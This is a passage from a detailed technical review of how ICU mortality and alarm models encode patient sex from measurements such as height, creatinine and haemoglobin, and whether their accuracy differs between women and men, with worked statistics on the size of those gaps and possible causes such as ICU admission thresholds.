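These falls let us estimate the lowest the original scores could have been. If the scores are AUROCs, the scrambled ones cannot be much below 0.5, which is guessing. A score that fell by 31.1% and ended at 0.5 or more must have started at 0.5 / 0.689 or higher, or at least about 0.73. The same calculation gives at least 0.70 for PhysioNet and 0.65 for MIMIC-III. The original scores could be a good deal higher, but even these minimums are well above chance for a linear probe.

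The quantum version lowered the gender score by a fifth or more and clinical accuracy by only a few per cent. But a lower score does not mean that the information has gone. Multiplying by a table of random numbers is almost always reversible, so projected records hold as much information about sex as the originals, but it is harder for these networks to extract. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with one matching pair of original and projected records could work out the table, though they consider the quantum version much harder to reverse.

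Neither this study nor Liao and Voldman's probed an untrained network or tested whether the models use sex. But together they show that both linear and multilayer probes can recover sex from recurrent and other networks, in Boston and across American hospitals.

### A null result from 2026

By contrast, in the closest recent work, *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) concluded that the representations they tested held almost no information about sex. They had a language model summarise each 48-hour stretch of an ICU record and turned the summary into a list of numbers. They then tried to predict sex from those numbers, from the outputs of two other kinds of time-series model, and from ordinary hourly tables, using data from MIMIC-IV, the Swiss database HiRID and a private dataset. Every predictor gave the same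 answer for every patient.

They did not probe a recurrent model trained to predict death or organ failure, so this isn't a direct replication. Still, Liao and Voldman had predicted sex from MIMIC-IV measurements with an AUROC of 0.857, and the two results can't both be right about what such measurements contain.

There are good reasons to put more weight on the earlier one, because a predictor that gives everyone the same label can still distinguish women from men. If it gave every woman a 45% chance of being female and every man a 35% chance, it would label all of them male, yet its AUROC would be a perfect 1.

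The predictors also predicted age poorly. An LSTM fitted to the hourly MIMIC-IV table had a squared error of 0.977, on what appears to be a scale where guessing the average age for everyone gives 1, so it explained only about 2% of the variation in age. Liao and Voldman distinguished older from younger patients in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.876, so the data almost certainly contained information about age that the test missed. The test could easily have missed sex too. Ji and colleagues' MIMIC-IV inputs included creatinine, haemoglobin and the volume of air in each ventilator breath, all of which differ between women and men.

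Language models that process clinical text are a different case, because notes often contain "he" or "she". *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) describes linear probes on models that summarise text from health records. When the probe used the average of a model's internal states, it predicted recorded gender with at least 99.5% accuracy. When it used only the state at the last word, accuracy was 76.9%. Training designed to hide gender reduced that to 70.0% without lowering accuracy from the average. An ICU model that uses both notes and measurements would probably encode sex almost perfectly, and a researcher who probed only one place in the model could miss this.

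### Body size

Liao and Voldman write that finding out what drives the encoding was outside the scope of their study. The differences between women and men in routine measurements are well known, however. These are typical figures for American adults, though normal ranges vary a little from one laboratory to another:

| Measurement | Women | Men | What blurs it in the ICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average height | 161 cm | 175 cm | Staff may estimate it or leave it out |
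| Average weight | 77 kg | 91 kg | Retained fluid can add several kilograms |
| Ventilator breath at average height | 320 mL | 420 mL | Applies only to ventilated patients |
| Haemoglobin | 12–16 g/dL | 13.5–17.5 g/dL | Bleeding, fluids and transfusion |
| Creatinine | 0.5–1.1 mg/dL | 0.7–1.3 mg/dL | Kidney failure |
| Upper limit of the corrected QT interval | 460 ms | 450 ms | Many heart and psychiatric drugs |

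Height is by far the strongest single clue. If heights vary by about 7 cm around the average for each sex, height alone predicts sex with an AUROC of about 0.92. An earlier version of the Oxford study, *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention* (Thakur, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), lists every input, including height and weight for all three datasets. For eICU, they divided height into five bands, such as 167 to 172.7 cm, but the bands would still give an AUROC of about 0.91.

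The same lists show that a network can encode sex without most of the blood tests. The eICU inputs included no blood results, and the only ones in the MIMIC-III inputs were glucose and pH. The information about sex must have come from body size, vital signs or patterns of care.

Height can help reveal a patient's sex only if staff record it. If they recorded it for one patient in five and the other measurements revealed nothing about sex, the AUROC over all patients would fall from 0.92 to about 0.63, because most comparisons would include at least one patient of unknown height. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which studies language models, makes the general point that a linear probe's score depends on the share of inputs that carry evidence of the attribute, the sample size, and the shape of the representation. A middling score can therefore come from weak evidence of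 sex in every record or strong evidence in a few.

Deleting height and weight would not remove body size from the record, because clinicians use both to decide on treatment. Many ICUs set the size of each ventilator breath at about 6 mL per kilogram of "predicted" body weight, which they calculate from height and sex:

$$\text{predicted weight (kg)} = 0.91 \times (\text{height in cm} - 152.4) + \begin{cases} 45.5 & \text{for women} \\ 50 & \text{for men} \end{cases}$$

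At a height of 170 cm, the formula gives a woman about 370 mL per breath and a man about 395 mL. The clinician puts the patient's sex into the formula and the result goes into the chart, so this clue isn't purely biological.

Drug doses can similarly hint at sex, but only through weight. A common starting rate for the blood thinner heparin is 18 units per kilogram per hour, or about 1,400 units an hour for a woman of average weight and 1,600 for a man. The clue disappears if the table lists the rate per kilogram. For urine output, a common minimum target is half a millilitre per kilogram per hour, or about 39 mL for the average woman and 45 mL for the average man. Actual output in intensive care can vary from almost nothing to several hundred millilitres an hour, so it is probably a weak clue by itself.

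### Blood tests and habits of care

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle, so it is higher in men, who have more muscle on average. Haemoglobin is also higher in men, partly because testosterone stimulates red blood cell production. Both differences are fairly large in healthy people and smaller in intensive care, where many patients of both sexes are anaemic and failing kidneys can raise creatinine to several times the normal level.

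A network can recover some of the information about sex that illness obscures by combining results. Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail, but urea depends much less on muscle. A patient with high urea and only slightly raised creatinine probably has little muscle, which neither result would show alone. That makes the patient somewhat more likely to be a woman, but also more likely to be older or very frail, so the pattern is weak evidence of sex.

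A model may also infer sex from which measurements are present or missing, most obviously pregnancy tests. In MIMIC's raw charts, urine collected through a condom catheter has its own entry, which identifies the patient as male, though researchers usually add all urine into one total. The MIMIC-III inputs of Thakur and colleagues included 17 markers for whether staff had taken a given measurement in each hour. Their eICU inputs included the type of ward, the reason for admission, the hospital and the part of the body where a nurse took the temperature. Any of these could differ on average between women and men.

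The evidence for care patterns is weaker than for body size because neither probing study tested care patterns separately. The drop from 0.832 to 0.714 on eICU is consistent with some of the trace coming from Boston's routines, but also with the other explanations.

### Evidence from heart and brain recordings

Recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs) also reveal sex. Chen and Seita (2026), in *TIBECG*, used ten-second segments from 6,386 hospital recordings, taking one lead (one of the twelve standard views of the heart) at a time. A network trained to predict sex reached a median AUROC of 0.792 across the leads and 0.847 on the best one, which is on the front of the chest.

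Chen and Seita's diagnostic network, which includes a GRU layer, produces nine scores for conditions such as atrial fibrillation and never received the patient's sex. From those nine scores alone, a very small second model predicted sex with a median AUROC of 0.673. Some of this probably reflects real differences in how often women and men have each condition. The figures are also slightly too high, because Chen and Seita kept the best of three attempts according to the test data. Even so, a medical network's final output, and not just its hidden layers, can contain some information about sex.

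An hourly ICU table probably contains little of the information about sex in an ECG. When Chen and Seita compressed each ten-second recording to 50 time steps inside a processing network, the sex predictor lost about 80% of its advantage over the nine scores. This suggests that the information is mostly in the waveform's fine detail. A table with one heart rate per hour has none of that detail, but a model that also receives the QT interval or the monitor's waveform would have some of it.

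Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues (2023), in *Sex-related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers*, asked which parts of a brain recording (EEG) reveal sex. They trained a very small network on 1,140 patients and tested it on 142 others. These are their accuracies, averaged over the two sexes so that always giving the same answer would score 50%:

| Version of the recording | Accuracy |
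|---|---|
| As recorded | 78% |
| After removing heart and eye signals | 74% |
| Cleaned, one frequency band at a time | 70–74% |
| Cleaned, time points shuffled | 68% |
| Cleaned, pattern across the scalp destroyed | 61% |

Scalp electrodes also pick up the heart's electrical signal, which seems to account for a small part of the apparent brain difference. Shuffling time points destroyed the shape of the waves but left much of the trace. When the researchers destroyed the pattern across the scalp, they could not distinguish the result from chance.

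Jochmann and colleagues also trained their network on a single ECG channel and got 58%, again indistinguishable from chance. Chen and Seita used larger networks and far more test recordings, and their results were better than chance.

### How weak clues add up

No single blood test comes close to an AUROC of 0.83 in very sick patients, but a network can combine dozens of measurements. Take a patient in a cohort where 43.4% are women, so the odds that the patient is female start at 0.77 to 1. Suppose that her creatinine is 1.6 times as common among women as among men, her haemoglobin 1.3 times, her weight 1.7 times and her heart rate 1.1 times. (These ratios are invented, but none is extreme.) If the clues are independent within each sex, the odds multiply:

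$$0.77 \times 1.6 \times 1.3 \times 1.7 \times 1.1 \approx 3.0$$

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% probability that the patient is female. Before these four unremarkable results, the patient was slightly more likely to be male.

A similar calculation works for the AUROC. Let $d$ be the gap between the average woman and the average man on some measurement, divided by the spread within each sex. If the values follow bell curves with equal spread, then

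$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_k^2}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and the second formula holds when the clues are independent within each sex. A clue with $d = 0.4$ is weak, with an AUROC of 0.61. This is what happens when a model combines several of them:

| Number of clues | Independent | Correlated at 0.3 |
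|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Twelve independent weak clues would be enough to match the LSTM's score. The last column assumes that the clues overlap, as height, weight and breath size do, and always in the same direction. In that case, extra clues soon stop helping. Real ICU measurements fall between the two columns, so a score of 0.83 probably comes from several different kinds of clue, or from a few strong ones, such as height, combined with many weak ones.

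### An experiment to rank the clues

An input-ablation experiment would measure how much each kind of clue contributes. It removes inputs and records how far the probe's score falls:

1. Sort the inputs into groups, such as body size, blood count, kidney and muscle, heart and circulation, and care patterns.
2. Train the clinical model on every combination of groups. With five groups there are 31.
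3. Fit a new probe to each model and score all of them on the same test patients.
4. For each group, average the AUROC that it adds over every order in which the groups could join.

Ventilator breath size belongs in the same group as height and other measures of body size, and so do doses unless the table lists them per kilogram. If the group isn't removed together, a researcher might delete height, see no change and wrongly conclude that height didn't matter. The same problem arises with the EEG results, where any one of the five frequency bands gave an accuracy close to that of the full recording. Removing one band would probably have reduced accuracy very little, even though each was informative.

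The averaging in the last step splits any remaining overlap between the groups of measurements. Suppose that body size alone gives an AUROC of 0.74, blood tests alone give 0.70, and both together give 0.80. Body size adds 0.24 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, an average of 0.17. Blood tests add 0.20 or 0.06, an average of 0.13. The two averages sum to 0.30, the difference between the combined AUROC and the 0.50 expected by chance.

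To separate biology from care patterns, the researcher would train one version only on markers showing which measurements staff took. A second version would use the measured values, but on the same schedule for every patient, such as one result per test per day, excluding patients who lack a result. If the first version scores well, the hospital's routines alone are enough to reveal sex.

Keeping the original model frozen and shuffling one group of inputs among the test patients takes less computation. It also tests the model the hospital has, whereas a retrained model may learn to use clues that the original did not. But shuffling creates impossible patients, such as someone 150 cm tall with heparin doses meant for a very large man, and the score might fall because the network was never trained on such combinations. Jochmann and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining after each change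 to the recordings.

Repeating the whole experiment on the raw measurements, without the clinical model, would show which clues to sex the network keeps. If blood count ranked high in the raw data but low in the hidden state, the network would have discarded most of that clue while learning to predict death. A third run on patients from another hospital would show which clues still work there. Body size and blood count should remain fairly reliable, and if care patterns lost most of their value, that would explain at least part of the drop that Liao and Voldman found on eICU.

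## How large are the accuracy gaps between women and men in ICU models?

In the studies that report results for women and men separately, the gaps are mostly small, and neither sex consistently gets more accurate predictions. The largest gap was in a language model, which missed 31% of deaths among men and 22% among women. An alarm system for circulatory failure was slightly more accurate for women on almost every measure, and an LSTM produced more false alarms for men. Apart from the language model's gap, and perhaps the LSTM's, none of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce.

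### The reported figures

In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Qwen3-32B each patient's data from the first day in intensive care, including sex, and asked it for the patient's risk of death. Their test set had 13,546 patients from MIMIC-IV, 1,965 of whom died.

*FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024) audited a system that sounds an alarm when it predicts circulatory failure within 12 hours. The system averages the predictions of ten gradient-boosted models, each of which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The test set had 5,086 patients from the Swiss database HiRID, 64% of them men.

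The LSTM in *Beyond Demographic Balance* predicted whether the patient would die in each of 4,400 MIMIC-IV stays, 494 of which ended in death. The study plots error rates for each sex but gives exact figures only for combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance with at least five deaths. The figures below are totals across those combinations, which include 468 of the 494 deaths. They are for a version of the LSTM with a new final stage trained on equal numbers of patients from every combination.

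*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) used data on emergency patients from the same Boston hospital. It reports one baseline model's results by sex, averaged over two tasks, predicting ICU admission and predicting death.

Only one model here, an older LSTM, definitely did not use sex as an input. It predicts death from 17 measurements over the first 48 hours, including height and weight. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) tested it on MIMIC-III, then on patients at Stanford, and then at Stanford again after retraining it there.

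In each cell, the figure for women comes first. A dash means that the study states no number for each sex.

| Model and task | Data | Sex an input? | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, death | MIMIC-IV | Yes | – | 77.7% / 69.4% | – | – |
| Alarm system, circulatory failure | HiRID | Unclear | 0.921 / 0.908 | 81.6% / 79.3% of events | 0.7% / 0.8% of time steps | 0.037 / 0.028 |
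| LSTM, death | MIMIC-IV | Yes | – | 78.7% / 82.1% | 20.0% / 23.1% | – |
| Emergency baseline, two tasks | MIMIC | Unclear | 0.674 / 0.669 | – | – | 0.276 / 0.331 |
| Older LSTM, death | MIMIC-III | No | No notable difference | – | – | Similar |
| Older LSTM, unchanged | Stanford | No | No notable difference | – | – | Worse for women |
| Older LSTM, retrained | Stanford | No | Higher for women | – | – | Worse for women |

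A model can have a small gap between the sexes and still predict poorly. The emergency baseline has almost the same AUROC for women and men, but both values are poor. A model that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 for both sexes and therefore no gap. Zhang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-4 treated demographic groups more evenly than conventional models did but predicted less accurately.

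### The model that did without sex

Röösli and colleagues found no notable difference between women and men in the model's AUROC or calibration on Boston patients. When they applied the same model to Stanford patients, it underestimated risk for both sexes, predicting an average of 7.0% when 10.2% of stays ended in death, and the error was larger for women. After they retrained it on Stanford patients, it ranked women's risk more accurately than men's but still underestimated women's risk by more.

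At Stanford, women died in 11.6% of stays and men in 9.2%, so a model that gave both sexes the same average risk would underestimate women's risk more than men's. In Boston the rates were almost equal, at 13.5% and 13.0%, so the same fault would have produced almost no gap.

The two hospitals also differed in how easily sex could be inferred from their records. Height, the strongest single clue, was missing from 81% of the Boston stays but only 10% of the Stanford ones. The retrained model may therefore have encoded sex more strongly. Röösli and colleagues did not probe the model for sex, so it is unknown whether any such encoding is linked to its accuracy gaps.

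*Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) found that deep networks tended to have lower AUROCs in groups with higher death rates. The alarm system fits this pattern, since men had the lower AUROC and more of them had circulatory failure (24% of the men in its test set, compared with 21% of the women). The retrained Stanford model does not fit, because women had both the higher death rate and the higher AUROC.

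### Why the measures disagree

AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so it can rise without the model flagging more deaths at a given threshold. Retraining the Stanford model raised its AUROC across all patients from 0.827 to 0.872, but the share of deaths it flagged at a 50% threshold barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%.

A starker example comes from *Beyond Demographic Balance*, in which one fairness method gave some training patients more weight than others. The resulting model had good AUROC and accuracy and raised almost no false alarms, but it identified only about 15% to 45% of deaths in a typical ethnic group, compared with about 70% to 96% for the original model and the other methods. According to Zhang and colleagues, van Schaik and colleagues (2024) similarly found in their work on monitoring ICU mortality models that conventional accuracy measures were not enough to reveal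 differences by race, sex and diagnosis.

Two groups can also have the same AUROC but different error rates. Suppose that risk scores follow bell curves with the same spread, that the AUROC is 0.85 for both sexes, and that the threshold gives women a false-positive rate of 20%. The model then catches 73% of the women who die. Now raise every man's score by a tenth of the spread. The men's AUROC stays at 0.85, because their order hasn't changed, but more of them cross the threshold:

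| | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.85 | 73% | 20% |
| Men, scores slightly higher | 0.85 | 77% | 23% |

The October LSTM shows almost exactly this pattern, with both rates about 3 points higher for men. If its scores also follow bell curves with equal spread, its error rates imply an AUROC of about 0.88 for each sex. It would then rank patients about equally well within each sex and give men slightly higher scores. Whether this favours men depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed death. According to the study, nobody can settle that without a clinically meaningful threshold or a stated weight for each kind of error.

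The language model's result could have a similar explanation. It missed fewer of the women who died, possibly because it ranked women's risk more accurately or because it gave women higher scores overall. False-positive rates for each sex would help distinguish these possibilities.

The alarm system was better for women on nearly every measure, and its alarms were slightly more reliable for them. But its calibration error was higher for women (0.037) than for men (0.028), so its risk percentages were slightly less reliable for women.

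### Alarms that sound during a stay

An alarm system makes a new prediction every few minutes, so its sensitivity can be measured per time step or per failure. Hoche and colleagues did both. In the 12 hours before a circulatory failure, the alarm was on for only 20.4% of time steps for women and 19.8% for men. But one alarm is enough to bring a doctor to the bed, and at least one alarm preceded 81.6% of failures in women and 79.3% in men.

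The timing matters as well, because an alarm five minutes before a failure leaves little room to prevent it. Hoche and colleagues measured the time from the first correct alarm to the event. A failure two hours into the stay can have at most two hours' warning, so they grouped events by the longest warning possible. These are the median warning times:

| Longest possible warning | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
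| Under 3 hours | 50 min | 45 min |
| 3 to 6 hours | 215 min | 220 min |
| 6 to 12 hours | 415 min | 395 min |
| Over 12 hours | 26 min | 35 min |

Women had 20 minutes more warning than men in the third group and about 9 minutes less in the last. The smaller difference could matter more in practice, because 9 minutes is a third of the usual warning for a woman whose failure came more than 12 hours into the stay.

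Both differences are much smaller than those between patients admitted for different reasons. The system caught 48% of failures among people admitted for neurological problems, about 35 points below its rate for everyone else. In the third group, the median warning for neurological patients was also about four hours shorter than for other patients.

### How large a gap chance can produce

A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same hospital would give somewhat different figures. The usual estimate of this uncertainty for an AUROC is a formula that James Hanley, a biostatistician, and Barbara McNeil, a radiologist, published in 1982. If $A$ is the true AUROC, and the test set has $n_1$ patients who died and $n_0$ who survived, the standard error is

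$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that the model ranks two random patients who died both above one random survivor, and $Q_2$ is the chance that it ranks one random patient who died above both of two random survivors.

Take the October test set, with 4,400 stays and 494 deaths. Assume that 43% of the patients are women, that both sexes have the same death rate, and that the true AUROC is 0.85 for each. Then there are about 212 deaths and 1,680 survivors among women, and 282 deaths and 2,226 survivors among men. The formula gives a standard error of 0.017 for women and 0.015 for men. Women and men are different people, so the two errors are independent and combine as

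$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{0.017^2 + 0.015^2} \approx 0.022$$

About 95% of samples would give a gap within 0.044 (1.96 standard errors) of the true gap. Even if the model ranked women and men equally well, a test of this size could show an AUROC of 0.87 for one sex and 0.83 for the other. Any observed gap below about 0.044 is therefore indistinguishable from zero.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the number of deaths, so doubling the number of survivors would barely reduce it. A test set would need about 4,900 deaths to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02. At the same death rate, that would take about 43,000 stays, more than the 38,766 that Liao and Voldman had for training and testing together.

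Sensitivity is even harder to compare. With these numbers and a sensitivity of about 80%, the gap between women and men has a margin of error of about ±7 points. The margin for the false-positive rate is only ±2.5 points, because far more patients survive than die. A study of this size can therefore detect a modest difference in false alarms but fail to detect a larger difference in missed deaths.

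Researchers often detect much smaller differences between two models than between women and men. Both models score the same patients, so much of the random variation cancels out, which doesn't happen when comparing two separate groups of patients. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) found its ICU mortality model 0.011 behind a gradient-boosted one on MIMIC-IV, with a 95% range of 0.005 to 0.018.

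Randomness in training also affects accuracy. The same study trained its model repeatedly from different random starting points, and the AUROC varied with a standard deviation of 0.002 on MIMIC-IV and 0.009 on eICU. If the AUROCs for women and men each varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.009, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. That is as large as the alarm system's AUROC gap, although averaging ten models should have removed much of this variation from the alarm system's results.

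### Which gaps are clear

The table applies these ideas to the reported gaps. A positive number means the figure was higher for women. The language model's margin is based on the assumption that women made up 45% of the deaths, about their share of the patients. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures where possible.

| Measure | Gap | 95% margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, sensitivity | +8.3 points | ±3.9 | Women do better |
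| LSTM, false-positive rate | −3.2 points | ±2.7 | Men get more false alarms |
| LSTM, sensitivity | −3.4 points | ±7.2 | No clear difference |
| Alarm system, AUROC | +0.013 | ±0.014 | No clear difference |
| Alarm system, share of events caught | +2.3 points | ±4.0 | No clear difference |

The LSTM's difference in false alarms is only just outside its margin of error. If there were no true difference, chance would produce one at least this large about one time in 45. This is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison, because the table has five rows and the studies it draws on report many more measures.

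No study here shows a clear overall advantage for men. The LSTM's higher sensitivity for men may be real, but the model also produced more false alarms for them, and it appears to rank patients about equally well for both sexes.

#### The alarm system's very small p-values

Hoche and colleagues describe the differences between women and men as relatively small but statistically significant, with a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-30}$ for AUROC. This seems to contradict the table because of how they calculated the p-value.

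The researchers drew 100 random samples from the test patients, with replacement, and calculated the AUROC for women and men in each. The spread of those results is a good guide to the uncertainty in each AUROC. But they compared the 100 figures for women with the 100 for men as if they were independent observations, so drawing 10,000 samples would have made the p-value far smaller without adding any patients.

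The margins in the table are calculated from the p-values. When 100 figures for women are compared with 100 for men, a p-value of $4 \times 10^{-30}$ means that a randomly chosen figure for women was higher than a randomly chosen figure for men about 96% of the time. If the figures follow bell curves, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96. For the share of events caught, the same calculation gives 87% and 1.1 standard errors.

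The alarm system may well work slightly better for women, since so many of its measures favor them. But these measures all come from the same predictions for the same patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

#### Problems with the language model's figures

The language model's gap is about four standard errors, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The model misses a smaller share of deaths among women than among men, which is the opposite of what its written reasoning might suggest. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, it counted being female as a sign of a better outlook. If it did this regularly, it would give women lower risk scores and miss more of their deaths.

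They tried three other prompts. The first instructed the model not to base its prediction on age, sex or ethnicity. The second added an instruction to reason step by step from the clinical evidence. The third included a similar past patient whose outcome the model had predicted incorrectly, along with the correct answer.

| Prompt | Deaths missed, women | Deaths missed, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
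| Basic | 22.3% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |
| Told to ignore sex | 26.7% | 33.6% | 7.0 points |
| Step by step | 20.7% | 24.2% | 3.5 points |
| Similar past case | 25.6% | 25.9% | 0.3 points |

Telling the model to ignore sex left most of the gap in place and made it miss more deaths in both sexes. The past cases almost closed the gap, which Zhang and colleagues report as a reduction of more than 90%. Part of that reduction came from missing more deaths among women, as the share missed rose from 22.3% to 25.6%. With about 880 deaths among women, that is roughly 29 more missed, compared with about 51 fewer among men. The remaining gap of 0.3 points has a margin of about ±4 points, so the true gap could be several points in either direction.

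More seriously, the reported sensitivities cannot all come from one set of predictions, because a model's overall sensitivity must lie between its sensitivity for women and its sensitivity for men. With the past cases, the model reportedly caught 74% of deaths in each sex but 85% overall. In the step-by-step figures, the overall sensitivity is 63%, which is below both the 76% for men and the 79% for women.

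The basic prompt and the instruction to ignore sex both pass this check. But the figures for the basic prompt imply that women made up about 37% of the deaths, and those for the instruction imply about 59%, when the patients should have been the same. The results by sex and the overall results probably come from different thresholds or different sets of patients. The 8-point gap is still the clearest in the table, but its size needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

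### Gaps within smaller groups

An average over all women can hide differences among them. The October study divided its patients into 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance. The LSTM predicted 17 of 18 deaths among Black women on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, but only 2 of 5 among Black women in the "other" insurance category. With so few deaths, the true sensitivity in the second group could be anywhere from about 12% to 77%. Half of the 30 combinations had five deaths or fewer.

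White patients are the only ethnic group with more than 100 deaths in each sex. The LSTM correctly predicted 71% of the deaths among white women and 77% among white men, a gap of 6 percentage points with a margin of error of about ±10 points.

AUROCs tend to be slightly higher for men. The study reports them for both sexes in six combinations of ethnicity and insurance, and they are higher for men in five. In the two largest groups, white patients on Medicare and white patients with other insurance, the differences are 0.023 and 0.025. The exception is Black patients on Medicare, where the AUROC is 0.146 higher for women, based on 18 deaths among women and 11 among men. If neither sex had an advantage, a split of at least five to one in either direction would still occur about one time in five.

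## What can produce a gap besides the encoding of sex?

A model could be less accurate for one sex even if its hidden state held no trace of sex. Staff may admit women and men to the ICU at different levels of risk, or treat and test them differently there. The training data may include too few women, and the same blood result may mean different things in women and men. Patients of one sex may also be harder to rank by risk, and random variation in training adds a small difference. There is direct evidence for most of these causes, but none of the studies below traces any of them to a subgroup gap in an ICU model. Some of the causes can also offset each other, so a gap near zero doesn't rule them out.

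### Who gets into the ICU

An ICU model learns only from patients whom staff chose to admit. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, the source of the emergency baseline above, mainly aims to estimate how high a patient's risk of death has to be before staff admit them. It uses 229,898 emergency visits by women and 195,189 by men at the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data. The visit data include survival outcomes only for admitted patients, so the paper has to infer the risk of death for those sent home.

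The model represents each visit in three steps:

1. A formula turns the first measurements and the patient's main complaint into an average risk of death for patients with that record. Age enters the formula once the patient is in hospital.
2. The patient's own risk is a random draw from around that average. The spread stands for whatever the clinician can see but the record lacks, such as slurred speech.
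3. If the risk is below a first threshold, the patient goes home. Between the first and second thresholds the patient goes to a ward, and above the second to the ICU.

The researchers fitted the model separately for each sex by finding the formula, spread and thresholds that best matched that sex's actual admissions and deaths.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk threshold for the hospital | 0.43% | 0.32% |
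| Estimated risk threshold for the ICU | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Admitted to the hospital | 46% | 52% |
| Admitted to the ICU | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Death rate in the ICU | 13.1% | 12.4% |

The difference between the ICU thresholds has a 95% range of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. Death rates alone couldn't have revealed this difference, because the thresholds concern only borderline patients, while death rates average over everyone in the ICU, including people so ill that any hospital would admit them.

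On these estimates, a man with a 4.8% risk goes to the ICU and a woman with the same risk goes to a ward, so the ICU data lack some of the less ill women. Suppose an ICU has records of 1,000 women, of whom 131 died. If it had used the men's threshold for women, it might have admitted another 200 with a risk of about 4.8%. About 10 of them would have died, lowering the women's death rate from 13.1% to 11.7%. Most of the missing women are low-risk survivors, the easiest patients to rank below those who die. Leaving them out would tend to lower the AUROC for women even if the model predicted risk as well for each woman as for each man.

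The study describes the differences as small and doesn't claim to explain them. Women might, for example, arrive more often when the ICU is nearly full, or have other illnesses that the model leaves out. The estimates also assume that staff base ICU admission on the risk of death. But some patients are admitted for close monitoring even though they are unlikely to die. If more of those patients are men, the model would wrongly estimate a lower admission threshold for men.

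A hospital could check whether selection contributes to the gap by estimating every patient's risk on arrival, dropping ICU patients with a risk below 5.1% from the test set, and measuring the gap again. If most of the gap disappears, selection is a likely cause.

### Too few women in the training data

A network trained mostly on men will fit the patterns in men's records best. The extreme case is training on men alone, which Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) did in *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*. Their GRU-based network, RETAIN, predicted which patients with fatty liver disease would develop liver cancer within ten years, which is not an ICU task. For the results below, they hid the last two years of each record before the diagnosis so that the network couldn't rely on symptoms of an existing cancer.

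| Trained on | AUROC for women | AUROC for men |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| Men only | 0.834 | 0.914 |
| Both | 0.960 | 0.931 |

Training the network on men instead of women lowered its AUROC for women from 0.927 to 0.834. Training it on women instead of men lowered its AUROC for men by less, from 0.914 to 0.873. But the AUROC for each sex was highest when the network was trained on both, so much of what it learned from one sex must have been useful for the other.

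The cohort included only 272 cancers, and the AUROCs in the table had standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05 across test folds. Sex was also an input, so a network trained only on men could not learn how to handle an "F", which could account for some of the loss.

ICU datasets are much less lopsided than this, and even where men clearly outnumber women, models aren't obviously less accurate for women. The Swiss alarm system was slightly more accurate for women, although most of its test patients were men. A general shortage of women therefore seems unlikely to explain most ICU gaps, but women could still be scarce within one diagnosis or age group.

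The direct test of whether the share of women in the training data causes the gap is to train the same model many times, varying that share from perhaps 10% to 90% while keeping the numbers of patients and deaths fixed. If accuracy for women hardly changes between 40% and 60%, the training mix isn't the cause.

### The same blood result with a different meaning

Because women have less muscle producing creatinine, a woman with the same level as a man probably has kidneys that clear it more slowly.

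The equation that most American laboratories now use to estimate kidney function takes sex into account for this reason. For a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, it gives about 58 mL per minute for a woman and 77 for a man, where anything below 60 counts as reduced. A man of that age would need a creatinine of about 1.4 to get the woman's result. (The equation assumes a steady creatinine level, which many ICU patients don't have, so these figures are only a guide.)

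The original SOFA score makes no such adjustment. *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* assigns no kidney points for a creatinine below 1.2, one point from 1.2, two from 2.0, three from 3.5 and four above 5.0. The woman with 1.1 therefore gets no points, while the man with 1.4 gets one, although their kidney function is equally poor. Platelets cause a similar problem, because women tend to have more of them and SOFA gives points for low counts. Sex-specific cut-offs are possible. Li and colleagues, for example, counted a liver enzyme result as abnormal above 31 units in women and 40 in men.

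The effect on a model depends on whether creatinine is an input or part of the target. If it is an input and the target is death, training can partly correct the problem, provided that other measurements help the network interpret the creatinine result. Training cannot correct it when the target is the SOFA score, because the score has the same flaw. A network could then predict women's SOFA scores with zero measured error and still understate their kidney failure every time.

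#### Does SOFA understate women's illness?

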